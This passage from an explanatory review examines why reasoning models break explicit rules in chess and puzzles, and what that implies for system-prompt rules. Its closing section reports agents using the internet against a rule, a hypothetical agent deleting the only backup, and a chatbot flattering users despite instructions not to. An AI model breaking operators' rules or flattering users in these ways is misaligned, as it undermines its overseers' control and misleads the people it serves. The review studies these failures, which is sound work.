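| Drawn board throughout | 93.4% | 71.3% |
| FEN, then a drawn board, then FEN | 82.4% | 91.2% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the arithmetic needed to update FEN. When a knight leaves f3, the rank `2N2N2` becomes `2N5`, because the model has to add the vacated square to the two empty squares on each side. On a drawn board, it only has to replace a letter with a dot. Choosing a move requires reading the FEN but not rewriting it, so these results probably overstate how much FEN hinders a model choosing a move.

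In the bottom row, the model received FEN and had to answer in FEN, but it drew the board in between. With longer responses, it got 91.2% of positions exactly right, which it could hardly have done without reading the FEN correctly. A small model trained to write out the board can therefore recover it from these tokens.

Even before this training, Qwen3-8B often redrew a FEN position as a board when asked for the best move. The format should therefore matter most when a model has little room to redraw the board. This would fit GPT-5's much lower rate of illegal moves at moderate effort, although extra reasoning also gives a model more chances to check its move.

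A model that can redraw a board may not do so when it would help. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately to turn FEN into a drawn board, to update a drawn board, and to turn a drawn board back into FEN. On the full task, which combines all three, it got only 0.3% of positions exactly right.

The format made much less difference when models had to choose a move. After training, Qwen3-14B found the chess engine's best move in 19.9% of positions with FEN and 20.6% with drawn boards. The hypothesis is about legality, but Kim and colleagues don't report how often the chosen moves were legal in each format. They also leave open whether the differences between formats come from training data, model design or something else.

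Dionisopoulos and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of merged letters. In their preliminary tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly with plain FEN, FEN with spaces and a drawn board. If merged letters were a serious obstacle, the spaces should have helped. But Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model, and it was so weak at chess before training that it may have done badly in any format.

Developers of chess models had already tried to give every square its own token. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) replaced FEN's digits, which count empty squares, with dots so that every board had 64 characters. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) also wrote out the empty squares, and it forced one token per character after finding that Llama's tokeniser merged a pawn and a king into "pk". It reports that this made training more stable, which is a good reason to train on such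 a format but doesn't show how many of general models' illegal moves are due to tokenisation.

### Changing the notation

Pleiss and colleagues found the same main pattern whether they scored the moves in standard algebraic notation or in UCI. As Wen and colleagues point out, software can read a UCI move without the board. The illegal moves were therefore not just slips in algebraic notation.

However, each model gave both versions of its move in the same answer, so it probably chose once and wrote the choice down twice. The comparison doesn't show whether a model would choose a different move if asked for UCI alone. It also doesn't measure how well the model read the board, because the position was always in FEN. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other input encodings, and they recommend doing so.

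Kolasani and colleagues varied the board format in games against a random opponent. The table shows the scores of two models at low effort, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Board format | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn with chess symbols (default) | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Drawn with letters | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |

If FEN's digits were the main obstacle, the models should have done better with drawn boards, but o4-mini scored best with FEN and the format made almost no difference to Grok. With 30 games per setting, the gap between FEN and the board drawn with letters could easily be due to chance. The games also give only indirect evidence about legality, since the models could ask for a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the software showed them the position in FEN whatever the board format.

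Kolasani and colleagues used FEN in the runs without the command that lists legal moves, so o4-mini's 86.7% in those runs should be compared with its 95.0% for FEN, not its 73.3% for the default board. On that comparison, o4-mini did slightly worse without the command, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Other comparisons change more than the tokens. A list of past moves contains no digits standing for empty squares, but the model has to replay the game to locate the pieces. DeepSeek-R1's much higher failure rate with past moves than with FEN is therefore not evidence that FEN is easier for it to read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the same positions in FEN and in words, but asks models to evaluate them rather than make legal moves.

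A model may also do better with a notation because it has seen it more often in training, regardless of how the notation is tokenised. This may be why GPT-4.1 did better when given past moves in the format used by chess databases rather than in UCI. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that models have seen far more algebraic notation than UCI.

*Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (Feldman and Bucchiarone, 2020) trained a small GPT-2 model on about 23,000 chess games written as English sentences instead of chess notation, such as one saying that White moves a pawn from c2 to c4. The model never moved a piece off the board, but it occasionally made illegal moves. Misreading the text is only one possible cause of these errors, because the model also had to keep track of the position from the text alone.

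### Familiar boards have more merged letters

Merged letters should cause the most trouble where many pieces stand side by side, as they do in openings, yet models made the fewest illegal moves there. The starting position has 28 pairs of neighbouring pieces on the same rank. The unfamiliar boards held at most 22 pieces, which would form only about six such pairs on average if scattered at random. Merged letters therefore cannot explain why models made more illegal moves on those boards.

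Pleiss and colleagues suggest the opposite mechanism. The tokeniser may compress well-known positions into chunks that the model has learned to interpret, but split strange positions into single characters that mean little to the model. This would fit the results, but single letters and digits are among the most common tokens in any text, so the model more likely finds their arrangement unfamiliar than the tokens themselves. Pleiss and colleagues argue that even if their tokenisation explanation is right, a model that depends on familiar chunks has failed to generalise, because it should be able to work through a position character by character.

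There is also direct evidence that models can read FEN. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao accurately identified the pieces in a position, but GPT-4.1 and Claude often failed to give a legal move from the FEN alone.

GPT-5's results at moderate effort also suggest that a general inability to read FEN was not the cause, because nearly all its illegal moves came when it was in check. Such an inability should have caused failures on the other unfamiliar boards too. Misreading may still have contributed to the failures in check, because a model that misreads the position of a distant rook can often find a legal move anyway, but not if that rook is giving check.

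### Single digits on the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi avoids most of these reading problems. In a move such as `[1, 0, 2]` (disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2), each number is a single digit with punctuation or a space on either side, so it can't merge with another digit. No digit stands for a run of empty places either. The models still failed on towers of eight disks, which need only the digits 0 to 8.

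The token `1` could still cause confusion because it can mean either a disk or a peg, depending on its place in the brackets. Experimenters could test this by calling the pegs A, B and C, but the ambiguity seems unlikely to matter much, since the same format worked well for shorter towers.

A more compact format would also shorten the list of moves. That might reduce copying errors, but it would not help a model read the position.

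The Hanoi failures rule out tokenisation as a general explanation for broken rules, but it could still explain those in chess. Long solutions and models giving up can cause failures on tall towers even if tokenisation causes none.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to have given a reasoning model the same chess positions in several formats and counted its illegal moves. Researchers could do this with the 500 unfamiliar boards that Pleiss and colleagues built, using one model and keeping everything in the prompt except the board format the same. For the pinned knight, the formats would begin like this:

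| Format | The start of the example position |
|---|---|
| FEN | `4r1k1/8/8` |
| FEN with spaces | `4 r 1 k 1 / 8 / 8` |
| FEN with dots and spaces | `. . . . r . k . / . . . . . . . .` |
| Drawn board | the same symbols, with each rank on its own line |
| List of pieces | `Black: king g8, rook e8` |

Every version would also have to state whose turn it is, which side may castle and whether an en passant capture is possible. Comparing the first two formats would show the effect of merged letters. Replacing the digits with dots would show the effect of having to count empty squares, and putting each rank on its own line would show the effect of the layout. The list of pieces would remove the need to work out which square each piece is on.

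The experimenters should run every format at both minimal and moderate effort. If models compensate for FEN by redrawing the board, the format should matter more at minimal effort. They should also use a separate prompt to ask the model what is on each square, and count badly formatted answers separately from illegal moves.

The existing 500 boards are enough to detect a large effect. GPT-5 at moderate effort failed on 62 of them. If a clearer format cut that to 31, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance. Testing each format would take about 8.5 million tokens, at about 17,000 per move.

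If the failure rate at moderate effort stayed near 12% even with the list of pieces, tokenisation could explain very little of it. The main cause would then probably lie in what the model does once it knows where the pieces are.

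## Which step of applying a rule breaks down?

Most experiments that test the steps of rule-following separately find that models apply a rule correctly to an incorrect representation of the position, or apply it correctly many times before making an error. There is much less evidence that the design of language models prevents them from following explicit rules.

### Predicting the board after a few moves

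*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, from July 2025, includes a board-update test that asks for the position after one to five chess moves. All six models tested scored 0.0%. They were non-reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The models scored exactly zero, which may mean they couldn't write the new FEN at all. If they had gradually lost track of the position, they should have got at least a few of the shortest sequences right. Qwen3-8B, a similarly small model, got most positions exactly right after Kim and colleagues trained it on a one-move version of the task.

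The same models also had to pick the better of two moves. The versions trained to follow instructions were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The paper suggests that the models had seen too little chess in their original training, and that reinforcement learning could not make up for it.

### Sliding tiles

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested stronger models on the 8-puzzle. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty space, and the solver has to put them in order. The only legal move is to slide an adjacent tile into the empty space. No position needs more than 31 moves to solve.

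The models had to write out a full solution without running code. Each was given the same 50 puzzles, with a limit of 64,000 tokens and half an hour per answer. GPT-5 with thinking solved 8% of the puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules, 22% when it included three worked examples that redrew the board after every move, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules-only prompt and none with the others, and most of its attempts ended in an illegal move.

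The rule in this puzzle is so simple that an illegal move usually means the solver is wrong about where the tiles are. For example, one model in the paper made seven legal moves and then tried to slide tile 1, which was not next to the space. The researchers' software restored the last valid board and reported the mistake to the model, along with the length of the shortest solution from there. The model then solved the puzzle.

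With up to three such retries, GPT-5's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Restarting Gemini from the last valid board, with no comment on its mistake, raised the number of puzzles it solved from one to nine. A restart gives the model the correct position, which would help a model that had lost track of the board, but it also gives it another attempt from a board that may be closer to the goal. The experiment can't show how much each of these helped.

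### Only valid moves, and still no solution

Schepanowski and Ling then stopped requiring the models to work out which moves were legal. An external validator, ordinary software that checks moves against the rules, listed every valid move. The model chose one, the software updated the board, and a new prompt showed the new board, the new list and the previous move. Each model could make up to 50 moves per puzzle.

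No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5 returned to an earlier board in all 50 attempts, which ended each attempt immediately. Gemini did so in 92% of its attempts. GPT-5-mini did so less often, but it reached the move limit in 68% of its attempts. It made about 47 valid moves per puzzle on average but got only about six moves closer to the goal, by a rough measure of how far each tile is from its place.

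Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to judge legality. The new format is a more likely explanation, because GPT-5 had solved up to 30% of the same puzzles without the validator, and a list of valid moves is unlikely to have made it worse at planning. A model that writes a whole solution can follow one plan from start to finish, but in the new format it had to start planning again at every move. Su and colleagues found a similar problem on the Tower of Hanoi, where models that chose one move at a time got stuck in loops.

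The researchers also see the loops as a failure to obey constraints, because the prompt told the models not to repeat moves. That is fair when a model undoes its last move, but less fair for longer loops, because the prompt did not include earlier boards and the model could not detect that one had recurred.

### Edges that were not in the graph

A model can also get the position wrong when nothing moves. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave reasoning models a list of points and the lines, or edges, between them. The models had to colour the points so that no edge joined two points of the same colour, or say that this was impossible. The full list of edges stayed in the prompt.

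The harder set had 500 graphs with eight points and four colours. The researchers posed each graph as a maths problem and as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same colour of shirt, and asked each version five times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking gave wrong answers on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the story. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort made two errors in 5,000 answers.

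For most models, the main error was labelling a colourable graph as impossible to colour. Heyman and Zylberberg read the models' reasoning and found that it often included edges that were not in the graph. Each extra edge adds a constraint, which can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. The researchers then checked how many of these wrong answers would have been right if the extra edges had existed.

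| Model | Version | Wrongly called impossible | Right if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics | 39 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | friends | 16 | 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | mathematics | 143 | 17 |

These are the extremes. Invented edges account for nearly all such errors in some models and few in others. The models in the first two rows mostly applied the colouring rule correctly, but to a different graph from the one in the prompt.

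The invented edges also followed a pattern. The points were numbered from 0 to 7, and the edge models invented most often was generally the one between 6 and 7. In the story, it was the friendship between George and Heather, the last two names. The graphs were random, so nothing in the problems favoured these edges.

A model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer, so finding an invented edge there does not prove that it caused the error. Some models also invented edges and still answered correctly, in some cases because they noticed the mistake. However, the idea that invented details cause errors fits GPT-5's errors in ChessQA, where it sometimes put a piece on the wrong square or made one up. "State tracking" is too narrow a name for this problem, because the models misstated facts they could have looked up again in the prompt.

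### Do errors breed errors?

Even a model that starts with the right facts may go wrong as a task gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that tests only execution, because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model receives the next step of the plan as a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

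The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that had to answer without thinking. All but the smallest almost always got the first addition right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was still correct after 15 turns less than half the time. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the decline was not just a constant small error rate adding up.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers rose, so length alone was not the problem. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

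Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained mistakes.

Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the software did, may also have helped by letting the model start each turn afresh. Deleting the history helped the non-thinking models too, which supports the second reason.

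This makes self-conditioning a doubtful explanation for reasoning models' failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks, but doesn't rule it out. Sinha and colleagues put errors into the answers from earlier turns, whereas a model that writes out 255 moves in one go makes its mistakes in the text it is still writing. The experiment did not test whether thinking protects a model from being influenced by such mistakes.

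### How far one answer can go

Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula for accumulated errors (the chance of success is p^L) around, to calculate how long a task a model can complete. With a constant accuracy p per step, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, this rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. The three models would score almost the same on a short test.

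The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,750 additions. At that rate, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks 97% of the time. But a sum allows shortcuts that the Tower of Hanoi does not. Numbers can be added in any order and in groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, while each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the previous move. The result shows that a reasoning model of 2025 could repeat a simple operation thousands of times, but not that it could do so when each step depends on a changing position.

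### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their program asked the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and the easy method of alternating between moving disk 1 and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the program put both into the next prompt.

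Because a single error would have ruined the solution, the program asked for each move several times. It accepted an answer only when that answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Every series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

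p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution.

| Lead required | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | practically 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 short replies, so a lead of three was enough. The whole solution took more than three million replies.

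The outside program, not the model, supplied the method, stored the position, counted the votes and stopped after the right number of moves. It also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Error rates rose to around 10% in replies of more than about 700 tokens, because a model whose reasoning had become confused tended to keep writing.

The program checked that all 20 disks appeared exactly once in the new position, but not that the move was legal or that no disk lay on a smaller one. For about half of the moves, the model had to find the only legal move that did not involve disk 1, so it had to apply the rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one more than 500,000 times. The voting corrected its occasional errors.

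Short answers alone do not explain GPT-4.1 mini's success. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct position at regular intervals, and it still failed with around eight or more disks. Gemini had to work out how to continue from the middle of a solution, whereas GPT-4.1 mini had a method that needs only the previous move and the top disks. Gemini also had no voting to correct its mistakes.

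### The hardest step

One move took far more votes than any other. At step 10,241, the pegs held these disks, listed from bottom to top:

| Peg | Disks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 1 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

The previous move had involved disk 1, so the right move was disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1. Several replies instead moved disk 13 onto peg 2, with the explanation that the top disk there was 14 and that 13 may lie on 14. The rule does allow 13 on 14, but 14 was at the bottom of peg 2. The models had misread the first number in the list as the top disk, which is the last number.

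The model that made this illegal move stated the rule but applied it to the wrong disk, much as the models in the colouring study applied their rule to edges that did not exist. The right answer won only after 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why this position was so much harder than the others.

### When voting makes things worse

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of getting the step right to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this happens in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides.

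They also gave the model a correct method and asked it for one move at a time, along with the resulting position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini at low effort made few errors at any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 checkers of each colour, but only from 0% to 16% with 12.

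Pushkin and Abbé checked whether o4-mini, at low effort, had chosen the wrong move or had written down the wrong position after the right move. On the Tower of Hanoi, it mostly chose the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, it mostly wrote the new position incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, the model tended to write one too few. GPT-5.2, also at low effort, tended to write one blue checker too many. So the step that fails depends on the puzzle, and even on how the position is written, since each disk has its own number but every red checker is written as R. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but did not test this.

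Different models had trouble with different steps, and the same model did not always have trouble with the same step. In a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier.

Pushkin and Abbé used this to improve the voting. If the one-step answers disagree, their program prompts the model for eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and counts each answer's move for the disputed step as a vote. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. A 195-move solution took about 7 million tokens.

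### What theory says a transformer can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. Each layer can process all of the input at once. But when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do before it writes the next token, however long the input is.

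Written reasoning loosens this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can store a result in the text and continue from there. An idealised transformer can carry out any procedure that a computer can, provided there is no limit on the number of steps it writes. This means that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) applies this kind of theory to reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given point to another in a graph of points and one-way links. Theorists expect that a transformer cannot solve this for graphs of every size without written steps. This expectation depends on an unproven conjecture, roughly that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot do everything that circuits can do when the number of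 layers grows slowly with the size of the input. In the paper's experiment, transformers that could not write steps did no better than chance except on very small graphs.

Many puzzles are reachability problems, in which the solver must get from one point in a graph to another by following links. In the Tower of Hanoi, the points are positions and the links are legal moves. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so n disks have 3^n positions, or 6,561 for eight disks. A solver that searched this graph would have to write down a lot, but alternating between moving disk 1 and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it requires no search.

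*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, shows theoretically that small transformers can express some simple methods made for a particular puzzle more easily than general search methods. The paper also reports that putting such a method in the prompt substantially improved the performance of language and reasoning models and let them solve larger puzzles, though its abstract gives no figures.

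Shojaee and colleagues found no improvement when they supplied an algorithm, but they used the more demanding recursive one. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model may be able to follow one correct procedure but not another.

Neither theoretical result implies that reasoning models cannot follow the rules of chess or the Tower of Hanoi. The strictest limits apply to models that do not write out steps. These limits fit the finding that large models could not do more than six additions without written reasoning. They might also seem to fit GPT-5's many illegal chess moves at minimal effort.

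### A small network that plays legal chess

Mészáros and colleagues provide strong evidence against that last suggestion. Their chess network is a transformer with 270 million parameters, far smaller than a modern language model. It receives a position in FEN and outputs a move without writing any intermediate steps, and no software blocks illegal moves. The researchers trained it on about 528 million positions and held out certain kinds of positions for testing.

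| Type of position | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% |
| Two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| More pieces of a kind than a side starts with | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions of the variant Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

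It even made legal moves 96% of the time in whole games of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

A fixed number of layers is therefore enough to find a legal move in nearly every position, including many that look nothing like the training data. GPT-5 is much larger, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain why it failed on 65% of random boards at minimal effort. The network had the advantage of training only on chess, and the two tests used different boards, so the rates are not directly comparable. The network also received the complete position before every move, so the experiment did not test tracking a position through a long game.

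On the unfamiliar puzzles, all of the network's illegal moves involved pinned pieces. Pins can't explain its illegal moves in the last row of the table, where Black has only a king and so can't pin a white piece or give check. The network must have broken more basic rules there, such as how pieces move or the ban on landing on one's own pieces. It also rarely found a good move on those boards, matching the engine's first choice only 2% of the time.

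### A fixed limit or a gap in training?

These failures do not seem to come from a fixed limit in the architecture, because where a model fails depends on the help it receives. o3-mini almost stopped making mistakes in graph colouring at high effort, and GPT-5.2 could do its hardest step in Checker Jumping when it started a little earlier. The difficult steps also varied between models, even though all of them are transformers. A fixed limit would also make it hard to explain how a small network can play legal chess in a single pass.

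*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) offers similar evidence from Mamba, a network that is not a transformer. The researchers gave Mamba an external memory and trained it on Towers of Hanoi with up to eight disks. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The ten networks had the same architecture but varied greatly in how well they handled taller towers.

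It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some operations may be difficult for transformers without being impossible. Pushkin and Abbé connect the miscounted checkers to transformers' known difficulty with copying long runs of identical symbols. Self-conditioning may be similar, since it did not shrink as models grew, although training models to think removed it in the Qwen3 family.

A gap in training explains more of the evidence. It explains why small models improved when they were trained to update a chess board, and why the chess network succeeded. It also fits Chan's observation that Claude gave up on long lists of moves, which he attributed partly to training.

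But in other cases the models had the ability and information they needed and did not use them reliably. GPT-4.1 mini had read the top disk correctly from the list at hundreds of thousands of other steps, but got it wrong at step 10,241. Models also invented edges that contradicted a list in the prompt, and played atomic chess moves they had already refuted.

The models may have failed because training had not made them reliable enough, but that could explain almost any failure. The explanation becomes testable if it predicts that enough practice on varied positions will bring illegal moves close to zero on new kinds of positions too. The chess network comes closest to such a test so far. After training on half a billion ordinary positions, it made almost no illegal moves on moderately strange boards, but it still made them about one time in ten on the strangest ones.

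## What do these failures mean for rules that constrain AI systems?

Companies that build products on language models control them largely through written rules. Many of these are in the system prompt. An airline might tell its booking assistant to refuse refunds on certain tickets, and a software company might forbid its coding agent to use the internet. The illegal moves in chess and the Tower of Hanoi suggest an argument about such rules:

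1. Reasoning models sometimes break rules that they can state, even in games whose rules are exact.
2. The rules that companies write are vaguer than the rules of chess, and models have had less practice at applying them.
3. Putting a rule in writing therefore does not ensure that a model will obey it.

The conclusion is probably right, but direct tests of instruction-following support it better than the games do.

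### Are vaguer rules harder to follow?

Models broke exact rules in these games, though how often depended on the setting. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made illegal chess moves only on the unfamiliar boards. Ordinary requests from a company's customers may be more like the familiar positions.

Vague rules may not be harder to follow than exact ones. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models conversations in which the user set requirements along the way, then checked whether the final answer met them. A program checked the exact requirements, such as putting a keyword at a certain position in the text. Other requirements concerned things like tone or persona, and language models judged most of those. On average, the models met 37.5% of the exact requirements and 90.6% of the looser ones.

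*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a conversational agent used in a randomised trial. Countable rules, such as those about the length of its replies, changed the agent's behaviour. But it validated the user in 51.7% of its turns even though its prompt told it not to be overly agreeable. An instruction to challenge the user, which appeared in only one of two versions of the prompt, made no difference.

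The two results are consistent if compliance depends mostly on how far a rule departs from what the model would do anyway. Chatbots readily keep up a persona and praise people, but they don't habitually count words to place a keyword. Co and Konuganti chose their atomic chess positions because the rules there conflict with the model's habits, and they expect workplace agents to face the same conflict with company policies and with tools that behave unusually. If so, an exact rule that goes against a model's habits is riskier than a vague rule that matches them.

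The point about practice is also only partly true. Developers train models extensively to follow instructions, so a model may have had more practice with written requests in general than with chess positions where the pieces are placed randomly, but it may never have seen a particular company's refund policy.

### Short rules and long jobs

The Tower of Hanoi results may not apply to deployed rules, which rarely require thousands of exact steps. "Do not delete a backup without written approval" requires one check before one action, and a model that goes wrong at move 50 of 255 might still handle that check well. The illegal chess moves are closer to the deployed case, because each came from a single decision with the whole position in the prompt.

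But an agent may have to apply a short rule thousands of times. Suppose it breaks the rule with probability q at each action, independently of the others. By the same reasoning as for the moves of a tall tower, the chance of at least one violation in N actions is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With one violation per 1,000 actions and a job of 1,000 actions, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Average violation rate | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
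|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real violations probably cluster, as Doubao's failed chess moves did, and clustering lowers the chance that a given job contains any. If violations came in bursts of ten, the same average of one per 1,000 actions would mean one burst per 10,000 actions, and a 1,000-action job would have about a 10% chance of containing a burst. But a burst would do more damage than a single violation.

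Measured violation rates can be low. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied coding agents on jobs so long that the software had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. It measured how often agents then broke one of three rules. They did so in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) when the summary still stated the rule and in 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it, a difference that may be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the rule against using the internet.

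Each case pairs one rule with one summary and covers many actions, so the rate per action must be lower still. But at 0.3% per case, an agent would have a 50% chance of at least one violation after about 240 cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule, since a coding agent that breaks a rule by looking something up online invalidates a test, but one that deletes the only backup may ruin a company.

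### Direct tests of instruction-following

In 2025, it seemed that reasoning might make models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' direct answers with answers given after a prompt to reason step by step. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple requirements such as a minimum word count, and ComplexBench, whose instructions depend on one another. Llama 3 8B met 75.2% of the requirements on IFEval when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first.

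Most of these were ordinary models with a prompt asking them to reason. For models trained to reason, the differences were small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without thinking and 90.2% with it, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% compared with 83.3% for R1. Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped with formats and rare letters but also led models to add explanations that broke a limit or a ban.

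In the newer results, by contrast, reasoning helped. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B met every exact requirement on 22.3% of tasks with thinking off and 37.6% with it on. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. This matches the chess results, where more reasoning meant fewer illegal moves. The older and newer studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the models have changed or whether reasoning helps more with harder requirements.

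No model did well on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, meeting every exact requirement in 48.4% of them. The tasks were possible, because Xu and colleagues had kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve at least once in eight attempts. Adding requirements made success less likely:

| Exact requirements in the task | Tasks with all of them met (average of 14 models) |
|---|---|
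| 1 | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% |

If the models had met each requirement independently with a probability of 33.4%, they would have completed about 11% of the tasks with two requirements and 4% of those with three. They did better, partly because the 33.4% average mixes strong and weak models, and perhaps because the filter removed combinations that are hard to satisfy together. Models met requirements from the opening message as often as those from the last one, so forgetting was not the problem, at least in conversations of four to ten turns.

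A rule that covers a whole answer may be harder to follow than one that covers a single part. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents with requirements that applied either to individual sections or to the whole text. The scores below are weighted averages of the requirements met, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Rules for single sections | Rules for the whole document |
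|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Company prohibitions usually apply to everything a model does, so the right-hand column is the closer comparison. But a drafting exercise is still very different from an agent carrying out tasks.

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow rules about their own reasoning. They paired 300 questions with instructions such as to reason only in French, in capital letters or without commas. On average, six open models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of the time when the same instructions applied to the answer. No model ever reasoned entirely in capital letters. This matters little to a user who reads only the answer, but anyone who tries to control a model's reasoning through instructions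 should expect frequent failures.

### The same rule in a different place

Whether agents obey a rule can depend on where they find it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models the same office tasks and rules, but put the rules either in the user's instruction or in a document the agent could find while working. All 12 models broke the rules more often when they were in the document. In one of the test's two conditions, GPT-OSS 120B broke them in 12.9% of tasks when they came from the user and 64.9% when they came from a document. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 1.5% and 66.0%. For six other models, the gap was only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

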